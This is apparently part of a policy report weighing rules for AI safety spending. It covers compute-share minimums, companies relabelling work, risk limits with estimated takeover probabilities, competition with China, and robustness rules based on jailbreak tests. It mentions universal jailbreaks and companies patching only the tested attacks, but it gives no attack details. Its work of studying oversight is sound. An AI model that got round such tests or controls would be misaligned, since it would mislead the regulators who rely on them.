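One objection is that a company could use 25% of its compute for safety and learn nothing useful. The experiments described earlier strongly support this objection as it applies to robustness. On one model, an $11 training method blocked far more attacks than a $192 method, and each later stage of post-training made the Tulu 3 models easier to jailbreak.

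Supporters of a minimum can reply that nobody has a better measure for long-term research. A regulator can test whether a chatbot resists an attack today, but not whether a study of models' inner workings will prevent a disaster in five years. A guaranteed share would also have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team when managers reportedly turned down its requests for extra chips.

The reply is weaker if safety researchers lack ideas or colleagues rather than chips. In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% speeds up the growth of safety knowledge by only 62%. But as AI systems do more of the research, compute increasingly supplies labour as well as experiments. The share of compute spent on safety should then reflect effort better than it did when safety teams consisted entirely of people.

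#### Companies can relabel their work

A company below its minimum could classify some capability research as safety research, and it might not have to lie to do so. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to include in a count of compute. Dean and Larsen also warn that managers may favour whatever improves the reported number without intending to deceive anyone.

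Random samples make large-scale relabelling risky. Suppose that a company has mislabelled a fraction *f* of the compute it reports as non-capability research. If the 30 published projects come from that pool in proportion to compute, the chance that at least one is mislabelled is

$$1-(1-f)^{30}$$

The chance that a report describes at least one mislabelled project is 96% if a tenth of the pool is mislabelled, 79% if a twentieth is, and 26% if a hundredth is. Outsiders would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the project's description, so these are upper limits on the chance of catching the company in one report.

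Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the framework that companies publish under SB 53, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial statements. SB 53's fines go up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $2 million an hour in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine would equal about half an hour of that spending.

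#### Safety work can make models more capable

Even safety research done in good faith may speed up the capability development that a minimum safety share is supposed to balance. Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to publish the work to discourage this. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay for all of it, while its competitors shared the benefit. Auditors would mostly need to check that the company had published its results, and would not have to judge the purpose of every experiment.

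If researchers have to publish everything, they may avoid experimenting on the company's best models and production code, which could make their findings less relevant to the models that matter. Lifland and colleagues would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for more. Robustness research would probably need many of these exceptions, because publishing a detailed description of a classifier or a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers.

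They don't expect publication to solve the problem completely. In their projections, the 25% for safety advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would, doubling the effective capability share from 5% to 10%. They think a competitive alternative would be to let companies keep safety research private, have auditors estimate how much any capability insights would be worth to the company, and adjust the minimum accordingly.

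The size of this side effect also matters when a government has to choose a share before it knows how well safety research works. Among the constant shares that Gan tested, committing early had little downside unless safety work also advanced capability. A government that expects large side effects should therefore want a rule it can revise.

#### One share does not suit every risk

A company that keeps a weak model on its own servers may need less safety work than one about to release a powerful model for anyone to download, but a fixed percentage requires the same share from both. The percentage also stays the same when a company discovers that its model is misbehaving.

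Lifland and colleagues accept much of this objection. They think a constant limit on capability research would slow development mainly at low levels of capability, when extra time is least valuable. They would eventually prefer a limit on risk, enforced by several independent assessors with access to each company. In their illustrative example, the assessors put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed, and expect regulation to reduce it to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three leading companies, that allows each an average risk of roughly 1% a month, which is a loose limit. They are highly uncertain about the real numbers.

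A limit on risk would reward safety measures that a compute share doesn't count, such as withdrawing a dangerous model, using a safer but less efficient design or paying for expensive monitoring. However, it depends on assessors accurately estimating the risk of something that has never happened, while companies press them for lower numbers. A government could also use these estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute rule is cruder but harder to manipulate, because everyone can see whether it applies equally.

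Rules can also combine fixed and adjustable parts. Lifland distinguishes limits that always apply from limits that take effect when a company reaches some level of risk or capability. The forum proposal is mixed in this way, since its minimum depends on a model's ECI score. Another option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, say those trained at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as such delays or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows development immediately and a delay has more lasting benefits.

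#### Another country may overtake

If only American companies had to move compute from capability to safety, Chinese companies might catch up. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months in research. A leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, Parrack estimates that the US company's research is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

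That is close to the square root of 3.5, so a square root gives an estimate of the proposed limits' effect. Suppose the Chinese company puts 66% of its compute into capability research, as Dean and Larsen's example company did before the cap.

| US company's capability share | Its research speed relative to the Chinese company |
|---|---|
| 66% | 1.9 times |
| 20% | About equal |
| 15% | 0.9 times |
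| 5% | 0.5 times |

By this estimate, the milder limit would remove the US company's speed advantage without making it slower than its rival. The August proposal would make it only half as fast, or about 0.7 times as fast if safety work adds the equivalent of another 5%. The estimate would be less favourable if China pooled its compute in one project or if US export controls on chips failed, and Parrack considers both possibilities.

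Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese developers depend partly on American progress because they copy algorithms and train on the outputs of American models. They put the American lead at four to eight months but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Slower American development would also leave more time to protect models from theft, and the government could relax the limits if China came close. These arguments support a temporary national limit better than a permanent one.

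The worry about falling behind is much weaker for robustness alone. The adversarial training in the spam experiments took at most 0.3% of pretraining compute, too little to decide a race between countries. Much larger projects, or safeguards that refuse many legitimate requests, could still put a company at a disadvantage.

### Spending rules, test results and disclosure

A government that wants robust models could require developers to spend a minimum share of each model's training compute on robustness. The evidence doesn't support a particular minimum, since the shares in the experiments ranged from well under 1% for spam filters to almost 90% for image classifiers. A minimum of 1% would cost about $2.25 million on the $225 million run used as an example earlier. A developer could meet it by using an inefficient search for attacks, and if a company protected its model with classifiers,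 they wouldn't count toward the minimum.

Requiring a particular test result avoids both problems, because the developer can use whatever method works. The rule would specify the harm, the attacker's budget and access, and what counts as a success. For example, it might require that outside experts, given a set amount of time and money, fail to get reliable help with a biological attack. The budget has to be finite because the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every leading system it has tested, so a rule that no one may ever find one would ban all of those systems.

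Such a rule would also adjust to stronger attackers, while a fixed robustness share would not. If the slope between attacker and defender compute were 0.5, the illustrative value used earlier, and the test doubled the attacker's compute, the developer would need four times as much compute for adversarial training or a better defence.

Luck makes a single test unreliable, though. Suppose an expert has 10 hours to break a system that takes 10 hours to break on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The system would pass 37% of the time, and a company that could try three times would pass at least once 75% of the time. If the system had to withstand five experts working separately for 10 hours each, it would pass less than 1% of the time. But a system that takes 100 hours to break on average would then fail 39% of the time, so a regulator would have to decide whether it is worse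 to pass weak systems or fail strong ones.

Companies can also fix only the attacks used in the test. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that testers found in GPT-5.6, but the Institute soon found others. Testers would need new attacks each time, enough access to find them, and separate tests for different kinds of harm.

| Rule | What an auditor checks | How a company could comply without becoming safer |
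|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety share for the company | GPU-hours and their purpose | Run experiments of little value |
| Minimum robustness share for one model | The same, within one training run | Use an inefficient training method |
| Required test result | Whether attackers with a stated budget succeed | Fix only the weaknesses in the test |
| Disclosure alone | Whether the published figures are accurate | Report a low share and change nothing |

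A rule about one model's resistance to misuse seems better based on a test result, since outsiders can measure that resistance directly. The case for a spending minimum is stronger for research on future risks, where nobody can measure the result in time. If a regulator combined the two in one percentage, a company could count cheap protection for today's chatbot as work on controlling much more capable systems, or the reverse.

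Disclosure alone is the easiest of these rules to adopt, and it would supply data that the others need. It wouldn't make a company pay for harm to other people or remove the commercial pressure to move fast. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, on which the companies will have to earn a return. But Dean and Larsen hope audited figures would let a company prove to its competitors that it had slowed down, which could encourage them to do the same. Companies can begin publishing such figures without a law.

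The proposed disclosures would need another category to be useful for robustness. Dean and Larsen's scheme would count most adversarial training as capability research and list classifiers separately, so readers still couldn't calculate any model's robustness share. A company could also report the compute used to train each model against attacks, including the compute used to find those attacks. If it published each model's results on a standard attack as well, researchers could begin to estimate how much that compute had improved robustness.
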